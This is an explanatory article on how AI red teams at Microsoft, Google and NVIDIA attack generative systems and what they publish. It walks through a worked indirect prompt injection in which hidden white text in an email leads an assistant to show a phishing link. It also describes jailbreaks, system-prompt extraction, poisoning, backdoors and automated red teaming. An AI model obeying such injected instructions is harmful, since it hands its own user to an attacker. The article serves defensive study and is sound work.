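# What AI red teams publish to help others secure generative AI

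## What an AI red team does and publishes

An AI red team is a group that attacks an AI system with its owner's permission, to find failures before they cause harm. Microsoft, Google and the chip maker NVIDIA each run one. Much of their work now concerns generative AI, meaning systems that write text, draw pictures or produce code on request. A red team reports its findings first to colleagues who can fix the system. All three companies also publish some of what they learn so that security staff elsewhere can protect similar products.

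### From war games to chatbots

In Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, the enemy's pieces were red and Prussia's were blue. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces red teaming from this game to the Cold War, when the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency applied the method to computers, and independent evaluators played the attacker against classified systems. In the 1990s "tiger teams" for hire did much the same work.

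The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has separate glossary entries for the older practice of red teaming and for AI red-teaming. A *red team* is a group authorised to imitate a possible adversary's attack on an organisation, showing what damage a successful attack does and what works for the defenders. The definition of *artificial intelligence red-teaming* is looser and doesn't mention an adversary. It covers any structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, often in a controlled setting and together with the system's developers.

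Ram Shankar Siva Kumar formed Microsoft's AI Red Team from cybersecurity experts in 2018, according to Ray's July 2024 feature for the company, *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*. Meanwhile, Forough Poursabzi was leading researchers who studied whether generative systems could cause harm, with or without an attacker, through bias or other faults that nobody had noticed in training. The two groups merged and added a neuroscientist, a linguist and a national security specialist, among others. The combined team therefore looks both for ways to break in and for failures that an ordinary user could meet by accident, such as an invented fact or an insulting stereotype.

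Practitioners do not all mean the same thing by "red-teaming." In *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study, staff at outsourcing firms described simulated attacks that look for technical risks, while five other participants stressed catching harmful content before release. Feffer and Sinha surveyed industry cases and research papers in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) and concluded that the term's exact scope remained unclear. Customers therefore learn little from a company's statement that it has "red-teamed" a product unless the company also says what it attacked and why.

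### An assistant that reads email

An assistant that summarises a user's email can illustrate most of the vocabulary. Its model is the trained network that takes in text and produces more text. Everything else, including the mailbox connection, the screen, the filters and the permission checks, belongs to the application. Microsoft's training module *What is AI red teaming?* recommends testing at both levels. Tests on the model alone show early how people might misuse it, and tests on the application find failures that the model's own safety mechanisms do not cover.

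Suppose the user asks what came in this morning. The application assembles one long text for the model, starting with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, such as "Summarise the user's email and be brief". The application adds the user's question. Then it looks up the morning's messages and adds them too, a step called retrieval, which lets the model answer from documents that were never in its training data. The model's summary may then pass through a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories such as harmless and harmful, so that the application can block harmful text.

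If the assistant could also send replies or delete messages, it would be an agent, an application that chooses and carries out actions through tools. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025) describes the loop inside an agent, in which software prompts the model, uses its output to select and run a function, and puts the result into the next prompt.

The user can attack this assistant herself. One way is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its training or rules forbid. She might tell the assistant to play a character who has no rules, or write a forbidden request in Base64, an encoding that the model can read but that its safety training may not have covered. Another way is prompt injection, in which a model obeys an attacker's instructions as if they came from its developer or user. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instructions in, for instance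 to make the assistant print its system prompt. This often works. NIST cites research in which a small set of fixed queries extracted more than 60 percent of system prompts for some combinations of model and dataset, so it is unwise to keep a password in a system prompt. An injected instruction can also be a jailbreak if it gets the model to produce forbidden output.

Indirect prompt injection doesn't require access to the assistant. In this example, the attacker is a stranger who knows the user's email address. He sends her an email that looks like an invoice reminder. Below the reminder, in white text on a white background, he adds a paragraph instructing the assistant to tell her that her mailbox is about to close and show her a link to renew it. She doesn't see this paragraph, but the application pastes the whole email into the model's input.

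The weakness lies in that input. The developer's instructions, the user's question and the stranger's paragraph all reach the model as one run of text, and nothing reliably marks the paragraph as only material to summarize. If the model follows the paragraph's instructions, it ends the summary with the warning and the link, which opens a copy of the company's login page. The user might well have distrusted a stranger's email, but this warning comes from her own assistant, so she types in her password and the attacker gains access to her account.

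NIST's taxonomy covers every element of this case: instructions in the invisible parts of a document, links to imitation login pages, and a victim who is the system's own user. The attack would be more dangerous if the assistant had permission to send mail, because the hidden paragraph could then include instructions to forward private messages to the attacker or send copies of the malicious email to everyone in the address book.

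The developer can add a line to the system prompt telling the model to ignore instructions inside emails, have a classifier scan incoming messages, and write ordinary code that removes from the summary any link whose address is not on an approved list. Defence in depth means using several safeguards, so that the failure of one does not by itself cause harm. Fraunhofer's *Defence in Depth* collects official definitions of the term. The plainest, Oman's, describes layers that guard against "failure of a single security component".

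Layers sometimes fail together, which weakens the argument for using them. NIST warns that the failures of detection systems built on language models may correlate with those of the models they monitor. Wording that gets past the assistant may also get past the classifier. The link filter does not depend on wording, so it is a more useful second layer than another model would be, but it does not stop a false summary that contains no link.

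Security posture is the broadest of these terms. In NIST's *security posture*, it covers an organisation's people, hardware, software and policies, and its capacity to react as the situation changes. For the email assistant, that includes whether anyone at the company would notice a login from an unfamiliar country the next morning and be able to lock the account.

### How red teaming differs from other tests

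A penetration test is also an authorised attack, usually on systems named in advance and with a particular goal. Testers might examine the mail server and the login page, find no faults in either, and approve a product in which the white-text attack still works. The failure comes from what the model does with words that the server delivered correctly.

A benchmark is a fixed set of prepared inputs with a scoring rule. AgentDojo, a benchmark that NIST lists, measures how vulnerable agents are to instructions hidden in the data that their tools return. Benchmarks let people compare models, but only on attacks that somebody has already written down. *Reality Check* (2025) recommends red teaming as a complement to benchmarks because it can simulate real-world use, and Microsoft's red team makes a similar distinction between the two. In a bug bounty, an organisation offers to pay outsiders for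 each flaw they report, and the outsiders choose where to look. NIST groups expert red teaming, bug bounties and automated assessments as evaluation methods, and cautions that current methods may underestimate what an attacker with more time, resources or luck could find.

Google's red team first defines an attacker's goal and capabilities, according to *How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026). It then works out the steps that would achieve that goal, whether they exploit the AI or an ordinary network vulnerability. In the email case, the goal would be the user's password, and hidden text would be one of several ways to get it. Fabian, who directs Google's red teaming, compares attacks on AI to social engineering, which means talking people into mistakes. A model may resist a prompt once and give in to the same prompt later, so the team can conclude little from one failed attempt.

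Google's red team may attack only systems that Google's parent company, Alphabet, fully owns and manages. It may not bribe or threaten anyone, and it may not touch real customer data, so it creates synthetic accounts to attack instead. It logs everything it does so that the blue team, the company's defenders, can tell an exercise from a real intrusion. Afterwards, the two teams review the log to see which attacks the defenders missed.

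Ray reports that Microsoft's red team then passes each issue to a separate measurement team, which judges how serious it is, and that other groups deal with it from there. The red team can show that white text fools the assistant, but finding out how often that would happen across thousands of mailboxes takes a different kind of test.

Majumdar and colleagues object that AI red teams still attack systems but no longer question the thinking behind them. They want the team involved from the first planning meeting, asking whether the product needs AI at all, and they complain that companies mostly probe finished models. The complaint about models doesn't fit Google and Microsoft well, because both tell their readers to attack whole products. Fabian holds that the vast majority of AI security problems appear only after a company has built the model into a product and let it act. The objection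 about timing is stronger, because the kind of exercise Google describes needs an existing system to attack.

### The forms of published guidance

The simplest form of publication is a list of lessons. Google's article gives four and suits someone who has to set up or direct a team. Microsoft's August 2023 post and the practical advice NVIDIA's team published in October 2025 also take this form. The index page of NVIDIA's *AI Red Team* lists 16 posts between December 2024 and July 2026, and half of the titles concern agents.

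Taxonomies sort failures into named classes so that engineers at different companies can compare findings and officials can write rules about them. NIST's taxonomy would file the stranger's email under "resource control", the ability to alter material the model takes in, and list its aim as an "integrity violation". *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) introduces a taxonomy that Microsoft and NVIDIA share, for businesses that run open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

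A case study follows one attack from start to finish. It is the most technically detailed kind of red team publication and the hardest to generalise from. One example is NVIDIA's April 2026 post on malicious instructions in AGENTS.md, a file that coding agents read for guidance on a project. The post is most useful to developers who build or use such agents.

Open-source tools are for people who do the testing. PyRIT, which Microsoft released in 2024, helps security professionals and machine learning engineers look for risks in generative systems. NIST names both PyRIT and a similar tool, Garak. Ray's reason for releasing such tools is that expert red teamers are scarce and tools make each of them more productive.

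Training courses are for beginners. Microsoft's module explains the two levels of testing in nearly the same words as the company's August 2023 post, and it uses the same example, the Bing chatbot. Because of this kind of copying, counting the documents that give a piece of advice can overstate how widely experts agree on it.

### What the publishers know, keep back and sell

These teams have information and help that outsiders rarely get. Google's team knows where the company is adding AI, draws on the company's intelligence about real attackers, and can call on the traditional red team to break into an internal system first when an attack requires it. An outside researcher who tried the white-text email would see only whether the link appeared, while Google's team can also ask the defenders whether any alarm went off.

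Much of that knowledge stays inside the company. Google writes up its exercises as "attack narratives" for the teams concerned, and Fabian and Rosenblatt's article names no product that failed and gives no success rate. Companies have good reason for secrecy, since details of an unrepaired flaw help attackers, and NIST lists limiting public information among the measures that can make attacks harder. But secrecy also lets the publisher pick the examples, so readers can learn that a failure is possible but not how common it is or which failures the company chose not to mention. Feffer and Sinha accept that private testing may work well, but say that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater".

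Siva Kumar (2026), in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, presents the External Red Team Alliance, through which Microsoft works with universities, independent researchers and regional experts. The alliance should widen the range of attacks the company tries, although it is still Microsoft's own programme.

Microsoft also has a financial interest in the security advice it publishes. It sells security software, and its security blog sits under a menu of those products. In October 2026 Hayete Gallot, executive vice-president of Microsoft Security, wrote that frontier models, the most capable ones on the market, "cannot be trusted". Windows Central's *New Microsoft guidance warns* pairs her warning with the company's proposed answer, "Guardian Agents" that watch and moderate what other agents do. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted'*,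 also covers the warning and the new security tools together. Gallot may well be right about the models. NIST, which has no product to sell, had already advised designers in 2025 to assume that a model exposed to malicious people will produce malicious output. Whether a second AI is the best safeguard is a separate question, and Microsoft has an obvious interest in the answer.

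## 2018 to 2023: from attacks on classifiers to the first guidance for generative AI

When Microsoft formed its AI Red Team in 2018, the typical machine learning product was a classifier, which took in a photograph, a file or a card payment and returned a label. The best-known attack was to alter the input. For example, after researchers added faint noise to a picture of a panda, an image recognition system labelled it a gibbon. Altering a malware file in a similar way might get it past a virus scanner.

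In SC Media's *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team*, Siva Kumar, the team's founder, recalls that most people in the security industry shrugged off the panda result because they thought it had no bearing on their own systems. His team had a mandate to make AI systems fail by any means necessary and, by his account, showed that the academic techniques worked in practice. The team also decided to publish its process, its tools and a taxonomy of the failures it had found.

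### Names for the failures

Siva Kumar (listed as Kumar in academic citations) wrote the taxonomy with lawyers and researchers at Harvard, most of them from its Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) lists 17 ways in which machine learning systems fail. Attackers cause 11 of these failures, and the other six happen without an attacker. For example, a program that had learned to avoid lava in a simulation could no longer do so after researchers moved the lava slightly.

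In seven of the 11 attacks, the attacker breaks no access rule, so a company that watches only for break-ins would miss them. To steal a model, for example, the attacker sends it ordinary queries and builds a copy from the answers. Researchers copied a credit-risk model this way with 1,150 queries in ten minutes. In a poisoning attack, the attacker contaminates the data from which the model learns. Researchers tried this on a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Making 8 percent of the training data malicious changed the recommended dose by about 75 percent for half of the patients. Other attacks among the seven use carefully chosen queries to recover private training data, or reveal whether one person's record was in the training set.

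The remaining four attacks look more familiar. A supplier abuses its access to a customer's data or hides a backdoor in a model, a criminal tampers with a model that other people download, or someone exploits an ordinary software bug.

The taxonomy gave people in different jobs the same words for these events. Kumar and his co-authors tested a draft with Microsoft's own teams and 23 outside partners, and noticed that developers and lawyers kept describing the new failures in terms of old ones, such as the theft of data files. They prescribed no defences, arguing that the right defence depends on the situation, and referred engineers to two companion documents for practical help. The threat-modelling guide helps developers work out, before release, how someone might attack their system. The bug bar is a table that rates machine learning vulnerabilities alongside traditional ones, with severities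 such as "critical" or "important", so an incident responder can rank a stolen model against other problems and start the usual procedure. According to Kumar and colleagues, all Microsoft engineers who build machine learning systems now have a threat model to work through before release, and the company's incident responders have a standard process for classifying vulnerabilities.

Outsiders started using the taxonomy fairly quickly. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) refers to the 11 attack categories. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) compares them with the Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of general kinds of software mistake, and treats each category as a possible new entry. The comparison seems right. Like the catalogue, the taxonomy describes general kinds of weakness, so a security team could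 learn from it what model stealing is but still had to test its own product to find out whether anyone could steal its model.

The list also doesn't cover attacks in which a model treats hidden text in a stranger's email as an instruction, a gap that nobody had much reason to notice in 2019. Its closest entries to a jailbreak are "perturbation", in which the attacker modifies a query to get the response they want, and "reprogramming", in which the attacker makes a system perform a task its makers never intended.

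### What 28 organisations said

In early 2020 Microsoft staff published *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), a study of how ready other organisations were for attacks on their machine learning systems. They interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure at each of 28 organisations, though at smaller ones these were sometimes the same person. The sample included no startups, and 10 of the organisations were in cybersecurity, so the study probably overstates how well prepared industry was as a whole.

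All 28 organisations said that the security of their AI systems mattered to the business, but only five said they had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst named targeted phishing and malware as the top threat and said of attacks on models, "This looks futuristic". Many analysts assumed that toolkits such as TensorFlow were already secure against such attacks because large companies had published them. One organisation that rented its models from a cloud provider expected the provider to deal with the attacks.

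The study reports that 25 of the 28 organisations lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems, a figure Microsoft repeated in later announcements. In the detailed findings, however, three government organisations did not answer the question satisfactorily, and 22 of the other 25 said that they lacked the tools. The 25 seems to include the three that gave no satisfactory answer. Leaving them out only lowers the proportion from 89 to 88 percent, so the conclusion still holds. The paper's tables of organisation types and most-feared attacks also have inconsistent totals, each adding up to 29 instead of 28.

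The interviewers also read out the 11 attacks from the taxonomy and asked which one would hurt the organisation most. Ten chose poisoning, six chose model stealing, and two chose altered inputs. Altered inputs like the panda were famous among researchers, but businesses that had thought about attacks were more afraid of bad training data. Kumar and colleagues suspect this was because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Microsoft took it down in 2016 after users got it to post racist messages. A financial technology firm in the study mentioned Tay when explaining its fear of inappropriate recommendations.

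Later research is consistent with this, but it also suggests that the sceptics had a case. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites interviews with 72 participants in which Boenisch and colleagues found low awareness of these threats, because practitioners put functionality first. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) cites 15 interviews that found evidence of real attacks on AI, but only rudimentary ones, so an analyst could reasonably have dealt with phishing reports first.

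Siva Kumar now describes his group as the industry's first red team for AI, but he and his co-authors wrote in the 2020 paper that Facebook had been first and that AI red teaming was unexplored for everyone else.

### A matrix, a tool and a checklist

The interviewers had asked for a searchable collection of attacks on machine learning, preferably as an extension of ATT&CK, a framework in which MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, sorts what attackers do by goal and technique. Microsoft and MITRE released such a collection, the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, in October 2020. MITRE lists 11 other organisations that helped, including IBM, NVIDIA, Airbus and the University of Toronto. Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems* cites a survey in which more than 80 percent of companies used ATT&CK in their security work, so their analysts could read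 the new matrix without learning a new system.

The matrix put the taxonomy's individual attacks into a sequence. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) explained that attackers rarely stop after stealing a model. They study the copy in private until they find an input that fools it, then use that input on the original. They may also start with an ordinary phishing email and move through the target's network before they touch a model. An analyst who knows the sequence can look for its early steps. Microsoft and MITRE also limited the first edition of the matrix to methods they had checked against models in commercial use, which answered the complaint that the subject was academic.

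MITRE warned that these weaknesses would not go away as ordinary bugs do. In Help Net Security's *A new threat matrix outlines attacks against machine learning systems*, it traces them to inherent limitations of the algorithms rather than to particular software or hardware. Every classifier gets some inputs wrong, and a vendor cannot patch that as it would a faulty program. By December 2021 the matrix had grown into MITRE ATLAS, which other organizations later incorporated into their own guidance.

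Counterfit let security teams carry out some of these attacks without a specialist. It began as a set of scripts, each written for one of Microsoft's own models, and its makers turned them into a general program that could attack many models at scale. Microsoft's later history of the project dates the release to 2020, but JasonCohen1892 (2021) shared the announcement in *New Blog Post* on 3 May 2021 as that day's news.

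The user runs Counterfit from a command line, points it at a model and chooses an attack. The attacks are published algorithms from existing research libraries, chiefly the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and TextAttack, and Counterfit provides one set of commands for running them. In a typical evasion attack, the algorithm changes an input slightly, sends it to the model, checks the result and repeats the process until the label changes. Counterfit logs the attempts. Microsoft recommended running the same scan regularly so that a team could set a baseline and see whether its fixes were working. Microsoft's own red team routinely used the tool against the company's AI services. An update in December 2021 added attacks that recover training data or copy a model.

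Microsoft released a risk assessment framework with that update, for organisations that wanted to examine more than the model. It argued that too much reliance on academic adversarial machine learning "oversimplifies the problem in practice". For each step from data collection through training to deployment, the framework describes a threat and recommends some practices. It also covers suppliers, backups and recovery plans. A company can use the framework to record its current practices, find gaps and measure later progress. In a testimonial in Microsoft's announcement, a security engineer at Boston Consulting Group said that his firm already followed best practices found in the framework.

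By the end of 2021, a security team could name an attack, place it in a sequence, rate its severity, run it and check the surrounding process. All of this depended on the team recognising a failure. That is easy with a classifier, for example when a picture of a panda is labelled as something else. A chatbot's answer has no correct label to compare it with, and people may disagree about whether it is harmful.

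### Two studies of language models, 2022

Siva Kumar dates the change to 2022, when his team got access to GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, before the public release of ChatGPT. "Suddenly, the tooling, taxonomy and processes we had built did not work," he writes in SC Media. The team had to reconsider who could be an attacker, because a teenager with no technical skill could now make a system misbehave by typing. Two AI companies had already begun to publish on the problem that year, one using a machine as the attacker and the other using hired people.

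*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), from Google's sister company DeepMind, used one language model to attack another, so human testers did not have to write the questions. A "red" model generated questions, the chatbot under test answered them, and a classifier judged whether each answer was offensive. The researchers gave the red model only the beginning of a list headed "List of questions to ask someone", and it continued the list until it had produced half a million questions. The chatbot, which ran on a model with 280 billion parameters, gave offensive replies to 18,444 of them, or 3.7 percent.

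They then trained the red model to attack better by reinforcement learning, a method in which a model tries things and gets a reward for success. The reward was the classifier's estimate of the probability that the chatbot's reply was offensive, and a penalty kept the red model close to its earlier way of writing. With a weak penalty, the share of offensive replies rose above 40 percent, but 78 percent of the questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?", because the red model kept exploiting the same weakness. A stronger penalty gave more varied questions but fewer offensive replies. Any automated red team faces this trade-off between variety and success rate. It makes a success rate hard to interpret on its own, because 40 percent could mean thousands of different faults or one fault found thousands of times.

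The chatbot also repeated at least 13 consecutive words from its training data in 1,709 replies. When the red model asked for phone numbers, 3,206 of 100,000 replies contained one, and some of the numbers belonged to real people. The chatbot gave out a hospital's number as its own. Perez and colleagues also let the two models hold conversations, and the share of offensive replies tended to rise as the conversation went on. The chatbot's next reply was more likely to be offensive when more of its earlier replies had been. They concluded that a system should end an offensive conversation as early as possible.

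The weak point is the classifier, because the method misses any kind of harm that the classifier misses, however many questions the red model writes. Perez and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that a hate speech classifier will not catch misinformation, and they present the method as a supplement to human testing. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) goes further, arguing that a team that starts with a ready-made classifier can find only harms that somebody defined in advance, and that defining the harms may be the hardest part of testing a new system.

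For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic, another AI company, hired 324 crowdworkers in the United States to make an AI assistant "behave badly". At each turn of the conversation, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Anthropic published the 38,961 attacks it collected.

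The crowdworkers did not know which of several models they were attacking. There were three sizes, and for each size four levels of protection:

| Version | How it worked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | One sample conversation to turn the model into an assistant | The baseline |
| Prompted | 14 sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | No clear improvement on the baseline |
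| Rejection sampling | The model wrote 16 replies, and a second model passed on the two that it scored least harmful | Hardest to attack, but often evasive |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Training towards replies that a model of human preferences scored highly | Harder to attack as the model grew |

The second row is the most useful for anyone who defends a product. In earlier tests with fixed inputs, the sample conversations had seemed to make a model much less toxic. The benefit disappeared against people who adjusted their approach as they went. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the fixed inputs were less hostile. The result gave developers an early reason not to rely on a system prompt alone. It doesn't prove that system prompts are useless, because fourteen sample conversations differ from a modern system prompt and the models of 2022 followed instructions less well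 than later ones.

Success was hard to define. Three reviewers read 1,000 of the conversations and rated the attacks again. Their agreement with the original attacker was 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. The reviewers' agreement with each other was only 0.55. Two red teams could therefore attack the same system, see the same replies and report quite different success rates.

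Ganguli and colleagues describe other problems with the data. About 50 workers produced roughly 80 percent of the attacks. Because the pay was per task, some of them filled in a template ("tell me an insulting term for X that starts with a Y") over and over. None of the attacks asked for malicious code, although the models had been trained partly on code. In informal tests, the company's staff found that a model would produce abuse if they asked it to play a malevolent character, but the published set contains no attacks of this kind. The researchers also could not be sure that a worker who asked for bomb-making instructions could tell whether the answer would work.

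Anthropic's researchers also had to decide by themselves whether to publish their data. It could help others build safer systems, but someone could also use it to train a deliberately harmful one, and a journalist could pick out the worst replies to embarrass the company. Anthropic judged that the benefits outweighed these risks. Its researchers complained that they had made the decision "in a vacuum", and that most companies have strong reasons to keep such findings to themselves. They called for shared norms on how to red team and how to release the results.

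### Microsoft's post of 7 August 2023

A year later, Microsoft published its own advice for security teams dealing with generative AI. The post gave readers three aims: to hunt for failures in AI systems before they cause harm, to defend those systems in layers, and to plan how their security posture would grow as the technology changed. It recommended testing both the model and the whole application, and listed five lessons, which SecurityWeek repeated almost unchanged in *Microsoft Shares Guidance and Resources for AI Red Teams*.

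The post's first lesson is that AI red teaming had become an umbrella term covering both security and what Microsoft calls responsible AI, which includes fairness and harmful content. Microsoft joined the two because both kinds of finding help a company decide which defences to pay for. This is sensible for a product owner, but it requires people with very different skills, whom a small company may not have.

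Given this scope, the next lesson is that the team must imitate ordinary users as well as attackers. Perez and colleagues had seen this need when their chatbot gave some offensive replies to innocent questions.

Microsoft's other two lessons on testing concern repetition. First, AI applications change quickly, so the team has to test them again in further rounds. A developer may rewrite the system prompt after user feedback, for example, which makes earlier test results out of date. Second, a generative model picks its words partly at random, so one failed attack proves little even on an unchanged system. The team therefore has to repeat attempts within a single round, and later guidance covered how many attempts to make. For both problems, Microsoft recommended automation and systematic measurement alongside the manual work.

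The post's last lesson is defence in depth, and it names three defences to combine: classifiers, the system prompt and limits on "conversational drift", which stop a long chat from reaching a point where the model behaves badly.

Microsoft limited drift in February 2023 by capping conversations with its new Bing chatbot at five turns. It did so less than two weeks after launch, because long sessions had produced strange and sometimes hostile replies. Perez and colleagues found that their chatbot grew more offensive as conversations went on, which shows why a cap can help. Ordinary software can enforce a cap, while the other two measures depend on a model's judgement. All three address what a chatbot says. The post doesn't cover what a system should be allowed to do, such as send an email or delete a file. That omission was reasonable for a search chatbot in 2023, but agents would later need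 those defences most.

Bing was also the post's main example. Before the launch, dozens of security and responsible AI specialists spent hundreds of hours attacking the whole search experience, and other experts had already tested GPT-4, the underlying model. Microsoft used their findings to decide what to measure and which safeguards to build before release. The post gives no failure counts, success rates or examples of faults that the team found and fixed, so readers could copy how the exercise was organised but could not judge how well it worked. The best outside evidence is the cap on conversations, which suggests that the specialists missed or underrated a problem that the public found within days.

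Most of the resources listed at the end of the post come from the earlier period: the bug bar, the threat-modelling guide, the taxonomy and the risk assessment. Only the guide for customers who build on OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud was plainly about generative AI. Yet Siva Kumar later said that the old taxonomy and tools had stopped working. He may have overstated the change, since poisoned data and stolen models remained real dangers and incident responders still needed a way to rank them. But a team that relied on the older documents in August 2023 would have found little on jailbreaks or indirect prompt injection.

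### Google and NVIDIA in the same summer

Google had introduced its AI Red Team a few weeks earlier, in July 2023, with a report that stays closer to traditional security. It describes six kinds of attack. Five of them (training data extraction, backdoors, adversarial examples, data poisoning and model theft) closely resemble attacks in the 2019 taxonomy, and only prompt attacks were new. Google's example is a mail service that uses a language model to detect phishing. The phisher adds a paragraph in white text that tells the model to classify the message as legitimate. This is indirect prompt injection, which Microsoft's post did not explain, and readers could try the example on their own products.

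Google's lessons are also more reassuring to a security department than Microsoft's. Google found that traditional red teams were a good starting point if they brought in AI specialists, and that ordinary measures such as locking down systems and models reduced the risk substantially. It acknowledged that some findings had no simple fix. Microsoft put more emphasis on what was new, including harm to ordinary users and the randomness of the models. But both companies wanted AI experts and security staff on the same team, and both recommended layers of defence.

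NVIDIA described its red team in June 2023, before either of the other two companies described theirs. The team consisted of offensive security professionals and data scientists, and it organised its work around the life cycle of a machine learning system, from the first idea through data collection and training to retirement. Its framework covers technical vulnerabilities, model vulnerabilities and "harm and abuse" together. The advantage is that testers examine the servers where a model trains as well as the finished chatbot. The framework resembles Microsoft's 2021 risk assessment more than Microsoft's 2023 post. Like the other two companies, NVIDIA explained how it organised its testing but published no failure rates that readers could compare.

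### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised internal and external red teaming of their models, with attention to misuse and to risks to society and national security. They also promised to share information about risks and good practice with one another and with governments. These commitments partly met the call for shared norms that Anthropic's researchers had made in 2022. Eight more companies, including NVIDIA, joined in September.

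The promises applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, and the text named GPT-4 as part of the existing frontier. A company could therefore put GPT-4 into a new product without red teaming and still keep its promises. The text did not specify how many tests to run or what counted as passing, and it set no penalty.

Microsoft went further in its August post, which repeated a pledge by its president, Brad Smith, that all high-risk AI systems would go through independent red teaming before deployment. The post does not define "high-risk" or specify whom the testers would be independent of. Siva Kumar later wrote in SC Media that his team had tested more than 100 generative AI applications, including all the flagship products in Copilot, the company's line of AI assistants. His team is part of Microsoft, so it can be independent of the engineers who build a product but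 not of the company that sells it.

The signatories intended the White House commitments to last until regulation covered the same issues. In October 2023 President Biden took a step toward such regulation with an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their red team results to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the federal reporting requirement.

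## 2024 to early 2025: searching for failures systematically

In its 2023 post, Microsoft told companies to attack their generative products but gave little detail on how to plan an attack or what to record afterwards. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's own red team does both. It draws on more than 80 operations, which had covered over 100 products by October 2024; an operation is one planned exercise and can include several products. *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the same team that same month, mentions more than 100 operations, but that figure looks like a count of products.

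### One operation, from the harm back to the fault

Bullwinkel and colleagues advise a team to start with the harm that someone could suffer and work back to the ways of causing it. They think a team that starts with a favourite attack is less likely to find anything that matters outside the test. If the harm is the loss of the email user's password, an attacker might use hidden text, which depends on the model, but might also exploit a bug in the page that displays the summary or an outdated program that opens attachments, neither of which does.

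The team doesn't have time to test everything, so it considers what the system can do and where people will use it. There is no point testing a small model with instructions written in Base64 if it cannot read Base64. More capable models may have other weaknesses. When the team tested Phi-3, a family of small language models from Microsoft, the larger versions followed instructions better, which may also make them easier to jailbreak. Use matters because the same model could help a novelist or summarise patient records in a hospital, where an invented detail would do far more harm.

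The team then attacks the whole application, mostly with simple methods. Academic attacks like the one on the panda picture use a model's gradients, which show how each small change in the input would alter the output. Computing gradients takes a lot of computing power and requires full access to the model, which most commercial products do not give. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that handwritten prompts often worked as well or better. In one operation, the team used such prompts and an application's ability to run code to extract private user data. A test of the model alone would have missed this, because the data and the code execution were part of the surrounding software.

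The team records each finding in a fixed set of categories, which it calls an ontology. Filled in for the email assistant, the record might look like this:

| Category | What the team records | Email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model or application under test | The whole assistant, including its mailbox connection and filters |
| Actor | The person whom the team imitates | A stranger who knows the user's address |
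| Tactics, techniques and procedures | The stages of the attack, the method used at each stage, and the steps that reproduce it | Getting past the safeguards (tactic) by indirect prompt injection (technique), with a copy of the email and the settings (procedure) |
| Weakness | The fault that makes the attack possible | The model cannot reliably tell the developer's instructions from text in an email |
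| Impact | The harm that follows | The user gives her password to the stranger |

The team uses the names of tactics and techniques from MITRE's ATT&CK and ATLAS where it can, so that analysts elsewhere will recognise them. The procedure is meant to help the engineer reproduce the fault before repairing it.

Recording the weakness separately from the impact is useful. A link filter protects the password, but the model still follows instructions in hidden text, and the next email might put a false bank account number into the summary. The product team may therefore have to build several repairs for one weakness.

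The actor in a record can be an ordinary user rather than an attacker, as when the assistant invents a deadline and the user misses a real one. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when it reaches somebody who did nothing to provoke it than when somebody extracts it with a jailbreak. They complain that most safety researchers assume hostile intent and overlook accidents.

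### A video component, a user in distress and an office scene

Three of the paper's five case studies show how much the work varies.

In the first case, the team examined an application that used generative AI to process video. It relied on an old version of FFmpeg, a common open-source program for handling video files. That version allowed server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets a server to send requests to places the outsider can't reach directly. A malicious video file could have given an attacker access to the service's internal resources. The developers fixed the bug by updating FFmpeg. They also moved it into an isolated environment without network access, which limits what an attacker can do with any future bug.

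The flaw in this case has an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration, and an ordinary penetration tester could have found it. It did not involve model misbehavior, and a team that only typed prompts into the product would probably have missed it.

In the second case, testers held long conversations with a chatbot, playing distressed users who had lost someone they loved, wanted mental health advice or intended to harm themselves. A reply can be polite and factually correct and still make things worse, so the team could not simply look for forbidden words. Microsoft's staff were working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for such tests, with scenarios, examples of acceptable and risky replies, and possible effects on the user ranked by severity. The published case includes no results or fixes.

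The record for the distressed user also shows that the ontology came from computer security. It lists "defense evasion" as a tactic, although a grieving person isn't trying to evade any defenses. The categories work well for the video component but less well for this case.

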